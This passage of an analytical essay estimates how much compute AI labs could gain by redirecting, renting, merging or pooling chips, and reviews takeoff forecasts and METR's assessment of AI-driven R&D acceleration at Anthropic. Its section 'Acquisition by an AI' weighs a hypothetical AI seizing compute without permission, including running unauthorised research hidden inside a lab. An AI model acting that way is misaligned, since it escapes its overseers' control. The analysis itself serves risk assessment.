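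These figures leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI could not redirect those chips. Counting them would add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's compute, or 50 per cent at most.

Redirecting compute from customers could be expensive for Anthropic. Its annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May 2026, and it was expected to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, a rate of $24 billion a year. If half of that compute served customers, as at OpenAI, Anthropic could free chips that cost $12 billion a year by giving up as much as $45 billion in annual revenue. It would lose less if cloud companies kept selling its models on their own chips. Even then, renting the same amount of compute elsewhere at two or three times the normal price would probably be better.

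A laboratory would turn away most of its customers only if it could not rent more chips, or if it expected a few months of faster research to be worth far more than the lost sales. It could instead restrict free use, raise prices or serve a smaller model, and lose the least profitable customers first. Researchers would get fewer chips than if most customers were cut off, but the laboratory would keep most of its income.

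### Companies that own their chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google has the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it owns about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, with almost 4 million of them in its own TPUs.

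Google probably had the equivalent of about 4 million H100 chips running at the end of 2025. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.6 million of these, though the true number could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million. If half of Google DeepMind's compute went to research, Google could increase the laboratory's research compute fivefold by giving it all of the running compute for research, without buying or renting more chips. Ordinary growth would take about 16 months to produce the same increase.

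To redirect its existing compute to AI research, Google would have to break contracts and weaken its most profitable products. About half of its machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's own models for business customers. Much of the rest runs recommender systems, the models that choose which content and advertisements people see. Anthropic is one of Google's cloud customers, so redirecting the compute would also take some away from a rival.

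Meta is in a similar position on a smaller scale. It owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and its laboratory used about 1 million, some of them rented. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought recommender systems used about half of Meta's chips.

### Renting from others

A laboratory without its own chips can outbid other users for compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 from xAI, the AI company that SpaceX now owns. Colossus 1 alone, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, added about a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, equivalent to a little over two months of ordinary growth.

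Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 an hour for each H100 equivalent, almost three times the $2 used in the estimate for GPT-4.5. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

In this case the chips came from another frontier developer, xAI. Colossus 1 held more than half of xAI's compute at its two Memphis sites at the end of 2025. The deal gave Anthropic's researchers some compute that xAI's researchers could otherwise have used, so it did not increase the total available for AI research.

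To increase that total, laboratories have to take chips from other uses. The five laboratories with the most compute used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If 16 million were running, the other 9.9 million served smaller developers, recommender systems, image and video models, robotics and other work. Renting all of them at $2 an hour each would cost about $170 billion a year, more than three times OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. At $5.70 an hour, it would cost almost $500 billion a year.

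Either figure is probably too low, because prices rise as one buyer takes a larger share. Many of the chips are also not for rent at any realistic price, because Meta earns its money from the systems that run on its chips, and other companies have already signed contracts for theirs. A laboratory could perhaps take over another million H100 equivalents in a year, but it would compete with other laboratories for them.

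### Mergers and government pooling

A merger combines the compute that two laboratories already have, without adding to the total. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged and kept half of each laboratory's chips for customers, the merged company would have 1.7 times OpenAI's research compute. It would no longer have to run the same experiments twice or train two competing models, and it could do a larger training run than either laboratory could alone.

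Competition authorities might block such a merger or delay it so long that the gain would not justify the wait. Engineers would also have to adapt each laboratory's software to the other's hardware. OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia chips, while Anthropic's compute includes Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at a single campus in Indiana. AI agents could speed up the adaptation.

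Governments could go further by ordering companies to lend their chips to a single national project. The United States could gain by far the most, because its five largest cloud and internet companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. If they also own 71 per cent of the chips that are running, they have about 11.4 million H100 equivalents in use. Paying the owners $2 an hour for each would cost about $200 billion a year, not counting the damage to companies that depend on cloud services. Some of the chips are in other countries, whose governments might object.

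China could pool much less. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the AI compute sold in recent years, or about 1 million H100 equivalents. Even if the Chinese government gave all of it to one laboratory, that laboratory would have less compute than OpenAI. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Some estimates put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 above 100,000, which is far too few to close the gap.

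The table shows how OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025 would have changed in each case if every chip went to research. It assumes that 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide.

| Compute used for research | H100 equivalents | Gain | Equivalent growth in chips | Equivalent AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's compute | 0.87 million | 1× | none | none |
| All of OpenAI's compute | 1.74 million | 2× | 7 months | 4 months |
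| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.93 million | 3.4× | 12 months | 6 months |
| The five largest laboratories | 6.1 million | 7× | 20 months | 10 months |
| All chips of the five largest owners | 11.4 million | 13× | 26 months | 13 months |
| All AI chips in the world | 16 million | 18× | 29 months | 15 months |

The fourth column uses the seven-month doubling, so a gain of *g* equals 7 × log₂(*g*) months. The last column compares the gain with effective compute, which has recently grown about tenfold a year according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The months are fewer in this column because effective compute grows through better algorithms as well as more chips. The column applies to a laboratory that uses all the extra compute to train a larger model.

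Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) infers many of these amounts from electrical power and spending, but the errors have a smaller effect than their size suggests. OpenAI's compute could have been anywhere from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100 equivalents, and across that range the last row would still equal 27 to 33 months of growth in chips.

### Acquisition by an AI

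An AI system might also acquire compute without its developer's permission. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a hypothetical AI that did this, and the researcher Carl Shulman considered a related case in the same debate. According to a summary of Shulman's post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a project whose software workers think faster than humans could find many innovative ways to acquire resources or capital. Neither author estimated how much compute an AI could get or how long it could keep it.

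The benefit depends heavily on how much compute the AI already has. Gaining control of 1 per cent of the world's running AI compute would give it 160,000 H100 equivalents. If it had started with 1,000, its compute would grow about 160-fold. If it were working for OpenAI and added them to the laboratory's research compute, the gain would be 18 per cent, equivalent to less than two months of ordinary growth. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* similarly argues that stealing or earning money for hardware would transform a project run by nine men in a basement but not a large government programme. The frontier laboratories of 2026 are much more like the government programme.

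Evaluations of self-replication test whether an AI agent can get access to a computer, copy a model to it and keep the copy running. If an agent succeeds, or breaks into an outside system during other work, some defence has failed and unauthorised acquisition of compute is a real possibility. But keeping a copy running on one server for a day is weak evidence that an agent could acquire thousands of accelerators and use them for months of research.

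Most of the world's ordinary computers have too little memory to run a large AI model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Four of Nvidia's B300 accelerators can hold it, but it would take more than forty gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, and they would have to exchange data for every token. An AI would need data-centre hardware to run copies of itself, and a few large companies own most of that hardware.

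Slow connections are a further problem for training. In the usual method, chips working on the same model regularly exchange their updates to its parameters. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes almost four and a half hours over an internet connection of one gigabit a second. If the chips calculated for a minute between exchanges, they would spend over 99 per cent of the time waiting. Developers can reduce the waiting by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often, but a large training run is still much easier in one data centre.

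Accelerators scattered across many sites are more useful for running AI researchers or small experiments than for a large training run, because each AI copy or experiment needs only a few chips close together. The same is true of chips that a company or government pools lawfully. Pooling could multiply the number of AI researchers and small experiments well before it allowed a much larger training run.

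Owners would also notice a large theft. Accelerators are expensive and scarce, so operators track who is using them, and a paying customer will complain if its work slows down. Owners can then disconnect the machines. A small theft might go unnoticed for longer, but it would hardly help an AI that already has a laboratory's resources.

An AI system that already works inside a laboratory faces fewer obstacles. The chips there have enough memory and fast connections, and unauthorised research would look much like authorised research. One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100 equivalents. If each H100 equivalent can run 4.3 AI researchers, that is enough for about 75,000 of them, or about 15,000 if they use tokens five times as fast. Misuse on this scale could support a large research effort that the developer had not authorised, though it would not change the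 laboratory's total compute.

### Why the gain comes only once

Once a laboratory has moved all of its chips to research, its research compute can grow only as fast as it acquires new chips. Losing its customers makes those new chips harder to pay for.

Suppose two laboratories start with the same research compute. One doubles its research compute by closing its service to customers, but can then no longer afford new chips. The other keeps its customers, and its research compute continues to double every seven months. After seven months the two have equal research compute, and after about 13 months the second laboratory has used more in total. Taking over other users' chips would also be a one-time gain, though it would give the first laboratory a longer lead.

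Extra compute has the greatest effect when AI systems do all the research, because the chips can run more researchers as well as more experiments. Suppose a laboratory doubles its research chips by moving them from other uses, which doubles research effort, and that the speed of research is proportional to effort. Suppose also that *r*, the return to research, is 0.7, so each doubling of efficiency takes 35 per cent longer than the last. If the next doubling would have taken 60 days, it now takes 30, and the following three take 40, 54 and 73 days. The fourth doubling is therefore slower than the next one would have been without the extra chips, but the laboratory completes the first three in about four months instead of eight.

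More compute helps less while people still do much of the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports that AI 2027 asked AI researchers how much having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress, and they thought it would be 40 per cent slower. If the same relation holds for increases, doubling the compute makes progress about 17 per cent faster, and 18 times the compute only about doubles its speed. Yudkowsky's 2008 guess that 10,000 times the computing power would give a tenfold speed-up leads to almost the same results. But the researchers were guessing about a cut, so their answers may be a poor guide to such a large increase.

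### When one step could be decisive

Yudkowsky's uranium comparison assumes that enough compute can turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. This cannot happen if elasticities are constant, because whether progress accelerates then depends on *r*, not on the number of chips. When progress is slowing, more chips make every doubling faster, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before.

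Under the CES formula, a laboratory could restart an intelligence explosion by acquiring enough compute, even when compute and labour are complements. With α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and 100 times today's cognitive labour, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 3.5. Suppose *r* is 3, so progress is slowing because the AI researchers have too few experiments to learn from. If the laboratory doubled its compute for experiments by turning away its customers, the threshold would fall to 3.2 and progress would still slow. If it increased that compute 18-fold by pooling most of the world's chips, the threshold would fall to 2.4 and progress would accelerate again. The acceleration would last until the amount of AI labour had grown about sixfold, when experiments would again become too scarce.

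A one-off gain in compute could also decide a race between laboratories. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, a lead of less than four months at the usual rate of growth. If Anthropic had moved all its chips to research while OpenAI kept serving its customers, Anthropic would have had about 1.4 times OpenAI's research compute. A laboratory that took over a rival's chips would slow the rival down as well as speed up its own research.

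Such a lead lasts only until the others respond, so it matters most if the important progress happens quickly. If the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 30 days and *r* is 3, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the model reaches infinite efficiency after 81 days, or about 41 days with twice the chips. The laboratory would need the extra compute for only six weeks, less time than a rival would need to catch up by buying chips. If progress instead takes years, a laboratory that gave up its customers for a temporary lead would probably fall behind those that kept theirs.

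## What do forecasts say when compute is part of the model?

A few extra months' worth of chips could decide a race only if AI progress became very fast. Several groups have built models to forecast how fast it could become. The models differ in whether they assume that the stock of chips keeps growing, and whether they assume that research needs chips for experiments or only for running AI researchers.

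### From the brain to the whole economy

Most of these models build on *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He estimated the effective compute needed to train human-level AI from the amount of computing the human brain does. He also split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of them than to do 20 per cent of them.

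Suppose this gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, crossing the gap takes four years. But AI that does a fifth of the research already helps people find better algorithms and design better chips, so growth can speed up. If, after two years, effective compute starts to grow a hundredfold a year, the crossing takes three years in total. Spending on chips also rises in Davidson's model, and research progress depends partly on how many chips are available to run experiments and AI researchers.

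With the values Davidson chose, the model predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier, because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected.

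Epoch AI extended this approach to the whole economy in GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Investment pays for the compute that trains and runs AI, AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for further investment. Compute growth is therefore a result of the model rather than an assumption. Tasks in GATE are complements, with a baseline σ of 0.61, so work that AI cannot yet do holds back growth. GATE's median values give AGI in 2034.

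### Better software on the same chips

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden leave out hardware growth, so compute stays constant. Their model starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises cognitive labour 900-fold. They assume a σ of 1 between labour and compute, so fixed compute puts no ceiling on research speed.

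Davidson and Houlden considered several estimates of how much faster software would improve at the start. Researchers interviewed by Forethought estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5, which implies 10 times for software if software accounts for half of progress. Their estimates were higher when they considered each source of the speed-up separately. A simple formula gives a factor of 2.8 for having 30 times as many researchers and 5.5 for thinking 30 times as fast, or 15 together. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

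Compute also affects their estimate of the returns to research. Like Eth and Davidson, they start from 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to account for other kinds of improvement, in their case to 4. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments no longer grows, and then to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware no longer grows either. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because returns will probably fall before AI automates all of the research, which gives 1.2. Without the two reductions for compute, the same method would give about 2.8.

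Davidson and Houlden drew random values for four assumptions and ran the model many times. In 57 per cent of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress in one year, at the recent pace of software and hardware progress combined. In 18 per cent, it made at least ten years of progress. They round these to 60 and 20 per cent, and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

With every assumption at its median, their formulas give about 4.4 years of progress in the first year. The table shows what happens when one assumption moves to either end of its range and the others stay at their medians.

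| Assumption | Range | Median | First-year progress at the low end | First-year progress at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research with fixed compute | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 11 years |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2–32× | 8× | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Room for better software, in years of recent progress | 6–16 | 11 | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Doublings of pace from twice as many AI researchers | 0.15–0.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 years | 4.6 years |

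The returns to research affect the forecast most, and estimates of them depend heavily on how much past progress came from growing compute. If the returns were 2.8, progress in the first year would rise from 4.4 years' worth to almost 11, which is nearly all that the median limit on software allows.

Another version of the model, which begins before full automation, supports the same conclusion. It raises the median returns to 1.7 and adds three years to the room for better software. The share of runs with ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. Including the need to retrain models hardly changes the main results and has much less effect than in Davidson's spreadsheet, partly because the initial speed-up already allows for training time.

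### How much better could software get?

Ten years of progress in one year is impossible on a fixed stock of chips unless software still has room for ten years of improvement. Davidson and Houlden assume it has room for between 6 and 16 years. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range corresponds to a 10^6-fold to 10^16-fold gain in effective compute.

One forecast starts from a rough estimate that a person's brain performs 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If training an AI researcher takes 10^28 operations and the result is about as good as a human expert, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as the AI's training. The forecast widens this to between 100 and a million times, then multiplies it by a further 10^4 to 10^10 for ways AI could learn more efficiently than people.

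The brain has about 10^14 synapses, which can be compared to a model's parameters, but it takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years. The Chinchilla study's balance of model size and training data suggests that a much smaller network with much more experience could learn as much with about 30,000 times less compute. People also spend little of their lives learning things useful for AI research, and they have to coordinate through language, which is slow.

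Davidson and colleagues used the same comparison for their earlier estimate of a 10^13-fold gain, the middle of a range from 10^9 to 10^17. They assumed a larger training run, of 10^29 operations, and allowed for greater gains beyond human learning.

These ranges are very uncertain. Nobody knows whether a rule fitted to language models applies to a brain. The extra experience would also need a source, and producing it with AI would take compute. Even if the limit is distant, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might not get near it. Davidson and Houlden concede that returns could fall much earlier if further improvements required enormous experiments.

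### Choosing better experiments

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses a model in which compute and human staff keep growing. The model separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Better coding lets a laboratory prepare experiments faster, but this helps less and less once its chips are busy. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep speeding up research when experimental compute is scarce.

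With the median values from December 2025, improvements in taste alone are not enough for an explosion, since each doubling of the speed-up from AI after full automation takes 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last. In some of the others, AI cannot become superintelligent without more chips.

The AI Futures Project also calculated how much compute changed its forecast dates. Its new model moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later than the model for AI 2027 did, from January 2027 to December 2031. Including experimental compute added about one year, and expecting slower growth in compute and staff added about another. Expecting less help from AI before that milestone added two years, and other changes added the remaining year.

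Forecast timelines shortened again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier. It had added two estimates, based on AI's effect on coding speed and on company revenue, to its estimate based on METR's time horizon, and all three gave similar dates. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent.

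Kokotajlo's estimates for coding show how such a forecast works. He thinks AI makes coders twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The speedup minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. The calculation doesn't include compute, but the trend may well depend on compute growth.

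The full model includes compute, though in August it still used projections from December 2025. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, had since come to expect more spending on AI. With his values, the model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He lowered this to 60 per cent because it seemed too confident. The August version also simulates the leading company's training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. All of these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out deliberate pauses.

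The shape of the time-horizon trend can affect forecasts much more than compute does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures model can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last. The August update partly addresses this sensitivity, since the estimates based on coding speed depend much less on the parameter.

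Another critic, Naam, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. If he is right, full automation will take longer regardless of how many chips are available.

### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues studied how a slowdown in compute would affect the time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. They observed that OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' horizons had both grown at steady rates, and derived a simple rule:

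*future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)*

If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. A horizon that starts at two hours and doubles every seven months would reach a working month of 167 hours after about 45 months. If compute growth halves after two years, each later doubling takes 14 months, and the horizon reaches 167 hours after about 65 months. The slowdown delays longer horizons more because they need more doublings after it begins.

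OpenAI's spending projections implied that compute growth would slow from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that AI would then reach 50 per cent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80 per cent reliability would be delayed by seven years.

One test of part of the theory compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. Ten times the training compute gave about 2.8 times the horizon. However, many of these horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. If that flattening is real, a slowdown delays a week-long horizon by seven years instead of two.

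Their rule may also fit the past less well than it seems. In METR's later data, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. If compute growth did not speed up to match, something else lengthened the horizon. Kokotajlo thinks a likely explanation is that companies greatly increased reinforcement learning from 2024, which they cannot keep doing at the same pace. If he is right, the horizon would still be linked to compute, but total R&D compute would be too crude a measure.

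Whitfill and colleagues find that adding human staff to their model reduces the effect of a compute slowdown only slightly. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by 45 per cent instead of 50. Leaving out AI labour matters more, because human staff grow slowly compared with AI labour. If AI researchers could replace experiments, the delays could be much shorter. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until a software intelligence explosion begins.

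### More AI labour or more capable AI?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI examines what AI labour needs to produce an intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips. He defines efficiency as the research work AI does per chip on tasks it can already perform, and capability as the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Both must improve fast enough for an explosion to occur, because improving one is of limited use without improving the other.

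If AI can do half of all research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, research goes at most about six times as fast as with people alone, however efficient the AI is, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do every task but the chips supply only as much labour as the human staff, research goes at most twice as fast. Making AI more efficient increases the number of AI researchers, whereas making it more capable only spreads the same chips over more tasks.

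The two conditions for an explosion are

*growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1*

*rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1*

The first condition is that *r* exceeds 1 for the efficiency of running models. The capability condition is easier to meet when σ is higher, because AI can then more easily make up for the tasks it cannot do.

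Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their continuous growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, he calculates how many research tasks become possible as METR's time horizon lengthens. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. After removing the horizon growth that came from more compute, he gets a ratio of 3.45.

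Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to estimate one. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the simulations, and knowing its growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it grows fastest.

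Estimates of efficiency growth disagree partly because they treat scale differently. Based on the price of running open models at a fixed test score, efficiency appears to grow 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues identified improvements that work equally well at every scale, but these add only about 9 per cent a year. Using that figure alone would lower the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to about 0.1. However, the figure is for the efficiency of training models, not running them, and it leaves out many possible improvements.

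Tadepalli also says that experimental compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, "appears nowhere in the model". Training compute is missing too. A rough calculation can include experiments by giving labour and experimental compute equal weights in a Cobb–Douglas function. If research compute grew 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's compute spending did after ChatGPT's release, the efficiency ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.42. If better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments as quickly as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, the ratio falls only to 0.85. Both values are too low for an explosion, though 0.85 is well within the margin of error.

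### Where the forecasts disagree

| Model | Supply of compute | Role of compute in research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Grows with spending and better chips | Experiments and running AI | AGI in 2040, or around 2030 with newer data |
| GATE, by Epoch AI | Grows with investment | Experiments and running AI | AGI in 2034 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Constant | Experiments, with σ of 1 between compute and labour | At least three years of progress in one in 57% of runs, at least ten in 18% |
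| AI Futures Project | Grows as projected | Experiments, which better research taste makes more useful | Automated coder around 2028 on Kokotajlo's estimates |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Slows after about 2028 | Experiments alone drive algorithmic progress | Month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Constant | Only runs AI researchers | Conditions for an explosion met in 49% of simulations |

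The percentages in the table are for different events. Davidson and Houlden start with full automation and count years of progress, so a burst of progress that soon fades can count. Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, and he counts only self-sustaining acceleration.

Davidson and Houlden disagree with Whitfill and colleagues about an intelligence explosion mostly because they treat compute differently. Whitfill and colleagues give labour no weight in algorithmic progress, while Davidson and Houlden give it half the weight. If Davidson and Houlden gave it a quarter and changed nothing else, their median estimate of returns would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and progress would slow from the first day of full automation.

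Disagreements about when full automation will arrive come more from other assumptions than from assumptions about compute. Accounting for experimental compute moved the AI Futures Project's date by about a year, whereas changing the assumed shape of the horizon trend could move it by two decades. Forecasters also disagree about how well AI must perform before it can replace researchers and whether benchmark results carry over to real work.

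Hardware that AI designs or builds is another source of disagreement. Davidson's 2023 model and GATE include research on better chips, but the AI Futures model does not. Partly for that reason, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated in December that superintelligence has a 60 per cent chance of following an automated coder within three years, compared with the model's 43 per cent. His estimate for within one year was 30 per cent, only slightly above the model's 26.

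## Is compute limiting the speed-up observed in 2026?

Forecasters had to guess how much AI was speeding up research, because laboratories published little that outsiders could check. On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside measurement for one laboratory in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, the company's spending on inference for agents, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

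Most METR staff on the project concluded that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is a short record of a few models from a few months, and the estimate depends on models that nobody outside the company can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that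 METR's is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

METR gives reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae, but stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. If the estimate is right, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

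### METR's findings on compute

METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may still have contributed as much to progress as in earlier years. If it tripled in each of two years, it would help equally in both and could not explain why the second year was faster. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely because progress depends on scaling compute and returns diminish, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double the pace.

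METR's second finding is that it "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

However, compute can slow an acceleration without preventing progress. Algorithms would keep improving even under the low ceiling that the manufacturing value of σ implies. METR concludes that the lack of observed bottlenecks creates a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that there are no clear bottlenecks, but he leaves out METR's doubts.

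Outsiders cannot check either version because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

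### Could more compute for experiments or agents have helped?

METR's confident statement covers training compute only. Anthropic could also have sped up its research by giving it more compute for experiments.

Suppose algorithms used to account for half of all progress, and experimental compute and labour have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas function. If Anthropic had twice the experimental compute that its earlier growth would have provided, algorithms would improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast. This speed-up is almost a quarter of the measured acceleration, and about as much as METR attributes to causes other than AI.

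Experimental compute is a much less plausible explanation for the whole acceleration. For overall progress to run at 1.9 times the old rate, algorithms must improve 2.8 times as fast, which would take almost eight times as much experimental compute as the earlier trend would have provided. If that trend was 3.3-fold growth a year, experimental compute would have had to grow about 26-fold in one year. Anthropic's expected spending on compute in the second quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of $24 billion, was only about two and a half times its total expenses for 2025.

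Inference compute is harder to separate from AI's contribution. METR's 80 per cent presumably includes labour that Anthropic gained from running more agents as well as from better models. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. METR saw how Anthropic's spending on agents had changed, but those figures are not public.

If better models and additional inference contributed equally to a tenfold gain in labour, each multiplied labour by 3.2. The gain from additional inference will be hard to repeat once agents use a large share of the chips.

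### How much faster must researchers be?

Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Training compute has not grown faster, so Cotra reasons that better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If they used to provide half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they provided two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain. She then assumes that experimental compute and labour are about equally important, so she squares the range and concludes that researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

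Finally, Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find, so after several months researchers need a larger gain from AI just to keep up the new pace. She roughly estimates that AI now makes researchers ten times as fast, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The figure is close to Cotra's, but METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and a gain for each person is not the same as a gain for the company.

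If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, compute is already limiting the speed-up. If labour were the only input, researchers working ten times as fast would initially improve algorithms ten times as fast. Instead, they improve algorithms two or three times as fast, partly because they have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips.

METR's result is also some evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The table shows how much faster labour must become to speed up algorithmic progress by each of Cotra's two factors, under the CES formula with α = 0.5. The calculation leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find, and assumes that experimental compute stayed on its earlier trend.

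| σ | Labour needed for 2× | Labour needed for 3× | Ceiling on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4× | 9× | none |
| 0.83 | 4.5× | 12× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 5.2× | 22× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | out of reach | out of reach | 2× |

At a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour would not quite double the speed of algorithmic progress, so values this low are hard to reconcile with METR's estimate unless experimental compute also grew faster. The manufacturing value of 0.71 fits well if algorithms are improving twice as fast, but less well if three times as fast. A doubling of overall progress is therefore too small to show whether AI research has a σ close to manufacturing's or the higher one Davidson expects.

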